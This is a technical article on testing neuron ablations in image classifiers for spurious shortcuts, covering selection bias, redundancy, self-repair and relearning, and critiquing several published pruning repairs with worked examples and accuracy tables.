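If none of 2,048 neurons has any effect, and the random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest measured effect will typically be around 0.34. An experimenter who picks that neuron and reports the same measurement is reporting only noise, and the expected effect on new images is zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions a well-known case in neuroscience, where analyses that selected and tested on the same data exaggerated correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

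To avoid this, the experimenter can split the images into two halves, using one to make every choice, including which neurons to silence, how many, and what value to replace their activations with, and the other for a single final test. Both halves need examples of every combination of class and concept, and an original image and its edited version must stay in the same half.

The comparison set should go through the same selection as the flagged set. If someone tries 50 combinations of flagged neurons and keeps the most effective one, the fair comparison is the best of 50 random combinations, not an average random one.

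### Predicting which classes will change

An experimenter who looks at ten classes after an ablation will probably find one that changed and a story to explain it. Writing down the expected result beforehand prevents this. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) shows how to make a vague claim about neurons falsifiable. No experiment could refute its weakest example, that feature-detecting neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function. A better version is that silencing such neurons lowers accuracy. The strongest version is that silencing neurons for a feature such as curves lowers accuracy on images containing that feature, such as round objects, and that the drop is larger for more selective neurons. This version also includes the result to expect if the information is spread across many neurons.

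*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a test of this type that silenced the top 10% of the face-selective units in a vision network and measured accuracy separately for four image categories. The paper concludes that the face-selective regions are necessary for recognising faces and selective in their role.

Shortcuts need a more detailed prediction, because silencing the right neurons should improve some results. For a skin-lesion classifier that treats coloured patches as evidence for "benign", accuracy in the four groups should change as follows:

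| Test images | Silenced neurons carry the shortcut | Classifier is reduced to guessing | All scores shift towards "malignant" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malignant, patch | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Benign, patch | Same or falls | Falls | Falls |
| Malignant, no patch | Same | Falls | Rises |
| Benign, no patch | Same | Falls | Falls |

The first column assumes that the replacement value is the neurons' usual level on images without a patch. All three explanations predict an improvement in the group that the shortcut harms. Nauta and colleagues' classifier recognised only 19% of malignant lesions with an added patch, so an ablation that made it guess at random would raise this to 50%. Results on images without a patch distinguish the explanations, so a prediction that leaves them out is too weak.

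The prediction should also state the size of the effect, such as "the flagged neurons will remove at least 30% of the concept effect, and more than 95% of random sets will remove less". Without a threshold, almost any positive effect can count as confirmation.

### "Fishing" and "pink" neurons in a land-cover classifier

Bai and colleagues also silenced neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT. This is a collection of 27,000 satellite images in ten land-cover classes, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. They labelled the neurons of layer 4, the last block before the classification layer, and looked for common labels that seemed unrelated to the task. "Fishing" was the most common, with 41.65% of the neurons. "Pink" and "purple" together accounted for 29.74%. They silenced each group and measured the accuracy for every class:

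| Class | No neurons silenced | "Fishing" silenced | "Pink" and "purple" silenced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual crop | 95.00% | 95.00% | 88.33% |
| Forest | 98.00% | 98.00% | 0.00% |
| Herbaceous vegetation | 93.67% | 93.67% | 0.00% |
| Highway | 96.00% | 96.00% | 62.00% |
| Industrial | 96.80% | 96.80% | 0.00% |
| Pasture | 91.50% | 91.50% | 0.00% |
| Permanent crop | 90.80% | 90.80% | 18.80% |
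| Residential | 98.67% | 98.67% | 0.00% |
| River | 92.80% | 92.80% | 76.00% |
| Sea or lake | 97.33% | 97.33% | 0.00% |
| Average | 95.26% | 95.26% | 24.33% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that the "fishing" neurons are irrelevant to the task. They also conclude that "pink" and "purple" are spuriously correlated with the six classes that fell to zero, and more weakly with annual crop, highway and river. Unlike the Tile2Vec experiment, this one has no random sets for comparison, but it does leave the classifier unchanged.

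The "fishing" result is suspiciously exact. Layer 4 of a standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, so the group contained about 853. If these neurons had contributed to the class scores, silencing them would have shifted the scores at least slightly, and a few borderline images would probably have changed class. The accuracies fit a test set of 2,700 images, where one more error would have changed one of them.

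These neurons are probably inactive on satellite images, so setting them to zero changed nothing. This is an inference, because Bai and colleagues do not report the neurons' activations on EuroSAT. Outgoing weights very close to zero would produce the same table.

A neuron that does not activate on satellite images could still get a label, because the probe images also included ImageNet and Broden, the annotated dataset used for *Network Dissection*. Some of the neurons may respond to ordinary photographs of people fishing, though it would be odd for 853 neurons in a land-cover classifier to do so.

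More speculatively, many of them may have had zero activation on every probe image. All the images would then tie, and the labelling tool might take the first ones in the list. ImageNet's first category is the tench, a freshwater fish, as *What does a platypus look like?* (2022) notes. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) found that many training photographs of tench show anglers presenting their catch. In *Image Captions are Natural Prompts for Text-to-Image Models* (2023), captions for tench images include "A man holding a fish on a river bank". A language model asked to summarise ten such captions could well answer "fishing". Whether this happened depends on the order of the probe images and on how the software breaks ties.

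Evidence from other networks shows only that silence on this scale is possible. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) counted neurons whose activation never reached 0.01 on any probe image. In the second-to-last layer, it found none in a ResNet-50 but 100% in one vision transformer. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) found that a significant fraction of a ResNet-18's 3,904 neurons became inactive during training on CIFAR-10, especially at high learning rates. The screening for silent neurons described earlier would settle the question with one pass over the EuroSAT images.

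If the neurons are silent, Bai and colleagues are right that they are irrelevant on these images, but the ablation tested nothing, because it would have had the same result whatever the label was. If the neurons are active, the null result would be much more interesting, especially for "river" and "sea or lake", where one might have predicted a drop.

If the "fishing" neurons were silent, that would also change how the other removal should be interpreted. The "pink" and "purple" group contained about 609 neurons. With 853 silent, at most 1,195 neurons in the layer were active, so the removal took out about half of the active neurons or more. Losing that many could do great damage regardless of what they detect.

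The random sets in the Tile2Vec experiment give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when arbitrary neurons are silenced. That system scores 36% when every neuron is silent. With the original classifier, silencing a random 50% to 57% of a layer removed between 44% and 69% of the accuracy above that floor. For EuroSAT, always guessing the same class would score about 11%, and silencing the "pink" and "purple" neurons removed 84% of the accuracy above that. This is a larger share than in Tile2Vec, but the networks and tasks are too different for the gap to mean much.

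Part of the collapse may also come from setting the neurons to zero, which removes their average contribution to each class score. If the 609 neurons normally add more to the score for "forest" than to the score for "annual crop", zeroing them lowers the "forest" score relative to the "annual crop" score for every forest image, whatever its colours. Without such a shift, it is hard to explain why six classes fell to exactly 0% while "annual crop" stayed at 88%. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average would show how much of the collapse remains without this shift.

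The experimenter could silence 200 "pink" or "purple" neurons at a time, compare the effect with that of silencing 200 active neurons from the rest of the layer, and repeat this with many draws. A separate set of 609 active neurons is not available, because only 586 neurons are both active and outside the "pink" and "purple" group. A random set of 609 from the whole layer would be an unfair comparison, since about 254 of them would be silent. If both kinds of draw do similar damage, the labels do not explain the collapse. If the "pink" and "purple" neurons do much more damage, the next step is to change the colours of the satellite images and measure whether the predictions change with them.

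## When silencing a flagged neuron changes nothing

Bai and colleagues silenced the "fishing" neurons of their land-cover classifier without changing its accuracy on any class, probably because those neurons were never active on satellite images. There are at least five other possible explanations when an ablation shows no effect. The neuron's label may be wrong, or later layers may ignore the neuron even though it is active. Other neurons may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the loss. The ablation may also have had an effect that the chosen outcome was too coarse to detect.

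None of these explanations implies that the classifier ignores the concept. If adding a coloured patch moves the margin by 4, the classifier uses the patch, even if silencing the flagged neuron changes nothing. We just don't know which neurons transmit the patch's influence.

### Checks on a single neuron

The concept tests on edited images already settle two of the explanations, because they reveal both a wrong label and a silent neuron.

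Inactive neurons are very common in some layers. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. In a layer of 250 neurons, only about 70 appeared to be active. Silencing these 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while silencing the other 180 had a negligible effect. Silencing a neuron picked at random from this layer would therefore change almost nothing about 72% of the time, whatever the neuron's label.

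The sufficiency test can show whether later layers use an active neuron. The experimenter takes an image without the patch and sets the neuron to the activation it has when the patch is present. If neither the next layer nor the margin changes, later layers don't use the neuron. If the margin changes, the neuron can influence the decision, and silencing it had no effect for some other reason, such as a second neuron carrying the same information.

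An effect can also be real but confined to a few images. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measured how much each neuron in CLIP's image encoder influences the output through later attention heads, which move information between positions in the image. For any one neuron, this influence was significant for fewer than 2% of the images. If silencing such a neuron caused a new error on a quarter of those images, overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point. It therefore makes sense to measure the margin separately on the images where the flagged neuron is most active.

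A null result has fewer possible explanations in the penultimate layer, because only the linear classification layer follows it and no later layer can compensate for the silenced neuron. If silencing a penultimate neuron removes none of the concept effect, then either its average response to the concept or its weight difference is zero.

### When several neurons carry the concept

Redundancy often means that many neurons each contribute a little. Suppose that 50 penultimate neurons respond to a patch and each lowers the margin by 0.08. Together they lower it by 4, but silencing any one of them removes only 2% of the effect because the other 49 respond as before. As in the earlier example with three neurons, the single ablation correctly measures a small effect, but an experimenter who only counts changed predictions would record it as zero.

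In earlier layers, redundancy can hide a neuron's effect completely. If either of two neurons can activate a later patch detector on its own, silencing one removes none of the patch's effect, and silencing both removes all of it.

Redundancy varies between networks. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) measured it in models that answer questions about images, by silencing attention heads that push the answer towards general knowledge and away from what the picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, silencing all 21 of these heads together changed many answers, and for 85.5% of those, silencing any one head alone would not have changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. But silencing individual heads still moved the margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so part of this apparent redundancy comes from counting only changed answers.

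The same problem affects experiments that remove neurons in pairs. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network that recognised 94.6% of handwritten digits. Silencing neuron 12 in its first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and silencing neuron 19 lowered it by 11.6. Silencing both made the network misread more than half of the sixes that it still recognised with either neuron silenced alone. Meyes and colleagues interpret such results as redundancy, which is plausible, but two neurons with nothing in common can also produce them. Silencing either neuron may lower the margin too little to change the prediction, while silencing both lowers it enough. Checking whether the joint fall in the margin equals the sum of the separate falls would distinguish the two explanations.

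*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* provides a better control, although it removes whole blocks of an image classifier instead of neurons. Removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, depending on the size of the model. Removing all blocks of one type at once lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the individual losses. In the control, each removal was replaced with a disturbance of equal size with shuffled channels, so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. Together, these disturbances lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 times the sum of their individual losses.

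Any disturbances that large would produce some of the excess, but most of it depended on the information in the blocks. For neighbouring pairs of blocks, however, the shuffled disturbances reproduced most of the excess. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects is therefore weak evidence of redundancy until the experimenter has compared it with the effect of shuffled disturbances.

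### Removing neurons in growing sets

Cumulative ablation is the standard way to look for redundancy. The experimenter ranks a layer's neurons by some score, silences progressively more of them from the top of the ranking, and records the outcome at each step. Amjad and colleagues chose this method because silencing single neurons often had a negligible effect in their networks. In the 500-neuron last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, classification failed only after they silenced about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy, so silencing 20 of them and seeing no change would have revealed very little about those 20.

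Ranking neurons across the whole network rather than within each layer can change the conclusion. One of the scores that Amjad and colleagues used was mutual information, which here measures how much knowing whether a neuron is active helps to predict the class. When they ranked all the neurons of a digit-recognising network together, silencing the least informative ones did more damage than silencing random ones. The least informative neurons were mostly in the first layer, which the second layer depends on, so this result doesn't show that informative neurons matter less. Within a single layer, silencing the most informative neurons generally did the most damage, though the pattern was less clear in networks with batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use.

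Any score that rates neurons one at a time can also miss neurons that matter only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off neurons where the class is 1 if exactly one of them is on. Together the neurons determine the class, but neither alone provides any information about it, so both would rank at the bottom.

For a suspected shortcut, the ranking should include every neuron in the layer that responds to the concept, flagged or not. The experimenter can silence the flagged neurons first, then add the others in order of how strongly they respond, and plot the share of the concept effect removed. If the whole signal passes through the layer, the curve will always reach 100% once every neuron is silenced, so the useful comparison is how quickly it rises relative to the curve for random sets. If 5 flagged neurons remove 3% of the effect and 60 responsive neurons remove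 90%, the flagged ones were a small part of a large group.

Testing every possible set of neurons is impossible. A layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion triples, and the total number of sets has 617 digits. Even 20 flagged neurons form about a million sets, which would take 12 days to test at one second each.

In the penultimate layer, no search is necessary because the shares add up, so the ten neurons with the largest shares are also the best set of ten. In earlier layers, researchers can use a greedy search like that of Zhou and colleagues, which repeatedly removes the neuron whose removal does the most damage. But this search may miss two redundant neurons, because removing either one alone changes nothing. One way to address this is to silence groups of neurons whose activations rise and fall together.

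### Training networks without selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided ablating single neurons because redundancy makes the results misleading. They changed the training instead, using the class selectivity score from the work of Morcos and colleagues:

loss = usual classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective neurons and a positive α rewards them. For a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, α = −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% at α = 5.

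Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 changed accuracy by only 2%. A VGG16 was slightly more sensitive, losing about 1% accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 10.

The penalised networks might have kept the same selective signals but spread each one over several neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. Even the best combinations became less selective as the penalty grew, so the training had suppressed selectivity and not just spread it out. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations were about equally selective with and without the penalty, so spreading may well be part of the explanation close to the output.

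These experiments show that a network can learn to classify well without many selective neurons. This makes it more plausible that a classifier could learn a shortcut without any neuron that responds clearly to the spurious concept. Silencing flagged neurons in such a network would do little, and the list of flagged neurons would reveal little about the shortcut. However, the experiments concern selectivity for classes rather than concepts such as rulers, and they don't show that an existing network doesn't use the selective neurons it has.

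### What a decoder can and cannot show

A linear decoder, or probe, is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the image, such as whether a patch is present. If it succeeds on new images, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it, because the decoder learns its own weights.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared decoding with ablation in four ImageNet classifiers. For each class and layer, they sorted the neurons into 16 equal-sized groups by how selective they were for the class and how active they were overall. They trained a decoder on each group to recognise the class. Separately, they silenced each group in the original network and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes.

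Silencing the groups of neurons that were best for decoding a class often had little effect. Decoders worked well on neurons that preferred the class and also on neurons that preferred other classes, since low activity in the latter is also a clue. The largest effects came from silencing neurons that were both selective for the class and highly active. Silencing one such group in AlexNet lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while no group lowered "junco", a bird, by more than 60.

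Hayne and colleagues set the neurons to zero instead of to their average values, which may partly explain why activity mattered. This choice does not affect their main point that a group of neurons can contain plenty of information about a class but have little influence on the network's output.

After an ablation, a decoder trained on the remaining neurons can also help show whether they still encode the spurious feature, though it would usually be unsurprising if they did. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained new linear classifiers on random subsets of the neurons in a ResNet-50's penultimate layer. Using 10% of the neurons was enough to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of pet breeds, although a dataset of flower species required 80% of them. A decoder could therefore probably still detect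 a patch after 20 flagged neurons out of 2,048 were silenced.

Redundancy was higher in a ResNet-50 trained to withstand malicious changes to its input. The *Salient Imagenet* flags came from a network of that kind, so other neurons in that network may carry much of the same information as the flagged ones.

A decoder's failure to detect the patch in the remaining neurons is more informative than its success. If a well-trained linear decoder can't detect the patch, the classification layer can't either, because it is also linear. This doesn't follow for earlier layers, because later layers may combine activations in ways that a linear decoder cannot. In the ISIC collection, only benign lesions have patches, so a decoder could predict patches fairly well just by recognising benign lesions. Training and testing it on pairs of images with and without an added patch avoids this.

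### When later layers compensate

Later parts of a network can make up for the loss of an earlier part without retraining, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models, where knocking out one attention layer caused another to contribute more. The paper also raises the question of whether the layer responsible for the output is the one that produces it in the intact network or the one that takes over.

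Attention makes some self-repair almost automatic. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example with three positions that have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output, their weighted sum, is 1. If the first position is blocked, the weights must still add up to 1, so the second position gets all the weight and the output remains 1. In a vision transformer, the effect of a watermark that covers several squares of the image could likewise survive an ablation at one of them. An ordinary convolutional network has no attention weights to redistribute, so it lacks this mechanism.

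Gandelsman and colleagues found signs of self-repair in CLIP's image encoder. When they set all the neurons in layer 9 to their average values, accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3%. Accuracy was lower, at 29.6%, when they replaced only the contribution that layer 9 makes to the output through attention heads and left the later layers undisturbed, even though this removes only part of the layer's influence. They attribute the gap to self-repair in the first experiment. Some of it could also come from the second intervention, which combines the altered contribution with later activity computed from the original one.

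An auditor needs to know whether the compensation was already present before the ablation. Suppose that neuron P responds to a patch and lowers the margin by 4, while a later neuron takes P's output as input and raises the margin by 3. Silencing P removes both effects, so the patch's effect shrinks by only 1. No backup has switched on, and 1 is the correct measure of P's net influence in the intact network. Now suppose that P lowers the margin by 4 and no other neuron offsets it, but a backup neuron takes over completely when P is silent. Silencing P then changes nothing, even though P normally produces the whole effect. The sufficiency test separates the two cases, because giving P its patch activation on a patch-free image lowers the margin by 1 in the first case and by 4 in the second.

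Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in language models is mostly opposition that was already present. They gave four models true and false statements and identified the one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of each model's preference for the right verdict. They then gradually weakened the signal in these neurons and measured what later components contributed. The contributions changed roughly linearly with the signal, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Many of the components were also opposing the verdict before any intervention.

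Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the main neurons, 16 reinforced them and 13 had no reliable connection. Lines fitted to the results at three signal strengths predicted those at intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also found layers correcting one another in ordinary operation, several times on nearly every word or word fragment. Both results come from language models, and Ahmad and colleagues selected their components for links to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may be quite different in image classifiers. The method is still easy to apply to image classifiers, since the experimenter can lower the flagged neuron's activation in steps and record the later neurons at each step.

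### Relearning after retraining

Retraining a network after silencing neurons may let it rebuild what it lost. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using small language models trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all neurons by the strength of their response to place names, removed the top half, and retrained the models on the same task.

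DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are correct, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. Neurons for place names had been most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before. After retraining, one that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", so retraining can also make neurons more mixed and harder to label.

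The evidence that this recovery is specific to the concept is weaker. In another model, DistilGPT2, the neurons selected for place names were evidently less essential than ordinary ones. Removing them lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

Image classifiers too recover quickly when retrained after losing filters. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two most important layers of a VGG-19. One pass through the training data brought top-5 accuracy, the share of images with the correct class among the network's five best guesses, back to within a percentage point of its original value. With about 80% of the filters removed, retraining still brought it to within 4 points. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* reports similar recovery after removing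 individual weights.

None of these experiments involved a shortcut, but retraining could restore one. If the retraining data still show patches only beside benign lesions, using the patch still reduces the loss, and other neurons can learn to detect it. The flagged neuron may stay at zero, so checking its activation would miss this. The experimenter needs to measure the concept effect on images again after every round of retraining, and preferably use data in which the patch no longer predicts the class.

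### From the results to an explanation

Several explanations can be true of the same neuron, so it is best to start with the easiest checks and run the rest even after one gives a positive result.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Adding the concept changes neither the margin nor the predictions | The classifier does not use the concept on these images |
| The neuron is active, but adding or removing the concept does not change its activation | The label is wrong |
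| The activation is zero on all task images, with and without the concept | The neuron is silent |
| The neuron responds to the concept, but forcing it high or low changes neither the next layer nor the margin | Later layers ignore the neuron |
| Silencing the neuron changes the margin, or changes predictions on a few images, but not overall accuracy | The outcome was too coarse |
| Silencing one neuron removes little of the concept effect, while silencing a group that responds to the concept removes much more than comparison sets do | Other neurons carry the same information |
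| Silencing the neuron changes the next layer but not the margin, and a later component's contribution shifts to offset the loss | Later layers compensate |
| Silencing removed the concept effect at first, but the effect returned after retraining | The network relearned the shortcut through other neurons |

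## What happened when flagged neurons were silenced to remove a shortcut

If a shortcut depends on flagged neurons, silencing them should make the classifier stop using it. At least three research groups have tried this as a repair. Each time the classifier improved slightly, but most of its sensitivity to the spurious concept appears to have remained. Repairs that refit weights or retrained the whole network worked much better, sometimes without removing the neurons that respond to the concept.

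### Neurons that respond to printed text

The oldest of these experiments, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (the 2022 paper on the labelling tool MILAN), used a deliberately planted shortcut. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each, and wrote the correct class name in the top-left corner of half of the training images. Each of the 1,000 test images instead had a randomly chosen class name, which was usually wrong. The classifier scored 58.8% on these images and 69.9% on images without the misleading text, so the text affected its decisions.

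MILAN then described 1,024 neurons, spread from the first layer to the last block. The researchers flagged the 300 whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". They silenced each one alone and recorded how much accuracy fell on held-out images. They then silenced the neurons cumulatively, starting with those that had reduced accuracy least when silenced alone. Silencing 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points.

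Removing unhelpful neurons might improve a classifier whatever they respond to, so the researchers repeated the procedure on all the neurons, ignoring the labels. This gained less than 1 point. The comparison is good because both sets went through the same selection, but it provides only one alternative ordering, so it doesn't show how much the gain would vary between other sets of 300 neurons, or between sets from the same layers.

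The 4.9-point figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the misleading test images to find the best number of neurons to silence. When they used only the held-out images to decide when to stop, they silenced 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points, or 31 images. That gain is probably more than noise. If the edit corrected 60 images and spoiled 29, for example, the standard error would be about 0.9 points.

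A more serious problem is the order in which they silenced the neurons. The held-out images came from the same distribution as the training images, so any text on them was correct. Silencing a neuron that helps the classifier read the class name therefore lowers accuracy on these images, so the neuron is ranked as important and silenced later. The procedure thus tends to leave in place the neurons most likely to carry the shortcut, and the 13 it removed may be among the least influential of the 300.

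A better ranking would start with the neurons whose ablation most shrinks the concept effect. Here, that effect is how far a wrong class name in the image moves the margin between the written class and the true one. Editing the text in or out would be unusually clean because it covers only a corner and the original pixels are available.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from weakening the shortcut. Accuracy on the held-out images also rose before it declined, although the text there was never misleading, so some of the silenced neurons were probably just unhelpful. If accuracy on text-free images had also risen by 4.9 points, the text would still lower the classifier's accuracy by 11 points. The experiment supports the claim that text neurons affect decisions more than the comparison neurons do, but it doesn't establish how much of the text's influence passes through them.

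### Artefact neurons in a melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues tried the same kind of repair on a medical classifier with shortcuts that nobody had planted. They trained a VGG-16 to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions, then used their tool SemanticLens to compare the 512 neurons in its penultimate layer with a list of spurious concepts that included hairs, rulers, plasters, ink marks and reddened skin. Judging by their relevance scores, the neurons for red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "other" (not melanoma), while a neuron for measurement scales counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

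They pruned 40 neurons linked to these artefacts, without further training. As an alternative, they removed training images that contained the artefacts, overlaid artefacts at random on other images, and retrained the network. The overlays break the link between artefact and diagnosis because they appear on lesions of both classes.

Both repairs slightly raised accuracy on test images without artefacts. The clearest improvement was for melanoma, from 71.4% to 72.8%. The whole test set has 2,533 images, so if a fifth show melanomas, this amounts to about seven more lesions classified correctly. The gain is also weak evidence about the shortcuts, because these images contain no artefacts.

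The more informative test added artefacts to clean images. For rulers and plasters, Dreyer and colleagues first located the object in a real image. They found a direction in the network's activations that separates images with the artefact from images without it, and computed a heatmap of the pixels responsible. After blurring and rescaling, the heatmap became a mask M with values between 0 and 1, which blended the two pictures:

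new image = clean image × (1 − M) + artefact image × M

The new image shows the ruler where M is 1 and the original skin where M is 0. The soft edges also copy some of the skin around the ruler, so a control should blend in a similar region without a ruler.

For red skin, they covered the entire image with a uniform pink at 30% strength. The pink was the average colour of test images with red skin, with red, green and blue values of 231, 128 and 151. For the red channel, the formula is

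new value = 0.7 × old value + 0.3 × 231

Pruning reduced the network's sensitivity to artefacts only slightly. With the red hue added, the pruned network still lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on lesions that were not melanomas. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity. It may have worked better than pruning partly because the retrained network had already seen artificial overlays during training.

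### What the red hue tests

Laying a hue over the whole image changes the lesion as well as the skin around it. If the red value is 200 for healthy skin and 60 for a dark lesion, the overlay raises these to 209 and 111. The lesion becomes much lighter, and the difference between the two shrinks from 140 to 98. Every other contrast in the image also shrinks by 30%. Dermatologists use a lesion's colour to diagnose melanoma, so even a classifier that doesn't use the surrounding skin might change its answer.

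It is also odd that accuracy fell on lesions that are not melanomas. The "red skin" neuron counted towards "other", so redness should have pushed predictions towards "other" and raised accuracy on these lesions. The hue may have acted mainly through neurons that respond to the lesion's colour or contrast, or it may have failed to activate the "red skin" neuron. Recording that neuron's activation with and without the overlay would help to distinguish these explanations. An overlay of the same strength in an ordinary skin tone would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from lost contrast.

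The 20-point loss is therefore good evidence that the pruned classifier is fragile, but weak evidence that it still uses red skin as a shortcut. The ruler and plaster tests measure shortcut use more directly because they change a smaller part of the image.

Dreyer and colleagues pruned 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer, so any effect an artefact still has on the margin must pass through the remaining 472. Pruning 40 neurons at random would remove 7.8% of the effect on average, so a slight reduction in sensitivity may be no better than chance.

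The flagged neurons had some influence, since pruning them reduced the size of the network's logits on real images with red skin or plasters. But this network was relatively easy to repair. Dreyer and colleagues had trained it with a penalty on neuron activity, which made neurons more specific and less redundant in their other experiments. Pruning flagged neurons may work even less well in an ordinary classifier.

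### Choosing neurons by where they look

Le and colleagues selected neurons by location instead of by name. They marked the spurious region in each image, such as the coloured patch beside a lesion, and computed a heatmap of the area that each penultimate neuron focuses on. After keeping only the strongest part of the heatmap, they defined the neuron spurious score:

score = average over images of (heatmap area inside the spurious region / total heatmap area)

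If 300 of the 400 pixels in a neuron's heatmap lie on the patch, the fraction for that image is 0.75. Le and colleagues averaged this fraction over 50 training images.

The score has several weaknesses as a measure of reliance on a shortcut:

- It measures location, not content. Le and colleagues show a neuron that seems to follow the edge of a patch but gets a low score, because its heatmap hardly overlaps with the patch itself.
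- It depends on the size of the region. A heatmap in a random position scores, on average, the fraction of the image that the region covers. This is small for a patch and large for the background of a bird photograph, so scores from ISIC and Waterbirds are not comparable.
- It takes no account of the weights that connect the neuron to the classes.
- It would probably miss neurons that a patch suppresses.

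In a ResNet-18 trained on the ISIC images, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Le and colleagues set the outgoing weights of all neurons scoring above 0.7 to zero. In one test they did no retraining, and in another they then fine-tuned the last layer on data with groups of equal size. The last column below is the gap in accuracy between malignant lesions without a patch and those with one, calculated from their results.

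| Classifier | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch | Malignant gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% | 20 points |
| Pruned | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% | 19 points |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% | 24 points |
| Pruned and fine-tuned | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% | 21 points |

Pruning raised accuracy in the worst group, malignant lesions with a patch, by 3 points, or about 25 of 821 lesions. Le and colleagues conclude that turning off these neurons improves robustness. However, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch also rose by 2 points, so the gap between the two malignant groups shrank by only 1 point. Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by 2 points. The changes on images without a patch can't come from ignoring patches. They suggest a general shift towards predicting "malignant",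 which can easily happen when zeroing weights removes the neurons' average contribution to the margin.

Fine-tuning the last layer raised worst-group accuracy much more, from 37% to 51%, but widened the malignant gap from 20 points to 24. Pruning before fine-tuning reduced the gap to 21 points. This is slightly better evidence for the pruned neurons' role, but showing that their high scores were the reason would require a comparison with pruning other neurons.

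### How much a small gain reveals

Silencing neurons with very different causal roles can produce a small gain in accuracy. Suppose a classifier recognises five malignant lesions, with margins (malignant score minus benign score) of 0.4, 0.8, 1.8, 3.5 and 6. If a patch lowers every margin by 4, the classifier recognises only the last lesion.

Suppose silencing the flagged neurons halves the patch's effect. The margins with a patch become −1.6, −1.2, −0.2, 1.5 and 4, so the classifier recognises two lesions instead of one. Halving the patch's effect therefore recovers only one of the four lost diagnoses.

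Now suppose silencing the neurons leaves the patch's effect at 4 and adds 1 to every margin. The margins with a patch become −2.6, −2.2, −1.2, 0.5 and 3. The classifier again recognises two lesions, but this time the neurons contributed nothing to the shortcut.

The 3-point gain therefore doesn't determine how much of the patch's effect runs through the neurons above 0.7.

A small share would mean that the list of flagged neurons is too incomplete to use for a repair. The flagged neurons could still have a causal role as part of a large redundant group. Le and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own list. Annotations helped them find some important neurons, but they could not find a complete set because they did not know how the neurons interact.

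### Refitting the last layer

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), is a popular repair that doesn't involve flagging neurons. It freezes the rest of the network and fits a new classification layer to a small dataset with the same number of images in each group. Since the patch or background no longer predicts the class in this dataset, the new layer should rely on it less.

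Le and colleagues compared this method with PruSC, which keeps the trained weights but learns which ones to switch off throughout the network. The table shows the worst-group accuracy and average neuron spurious score before and after each repair, and the share of last-layer weights each repair set to zero.

| Repair | Network and data | Worst-group accuracy | Last-layer weights zeroed | Average spurious score |
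| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFR | ResNet-18, ISIC | 37% → 71% | 80% | 0.40 → 0.39 |
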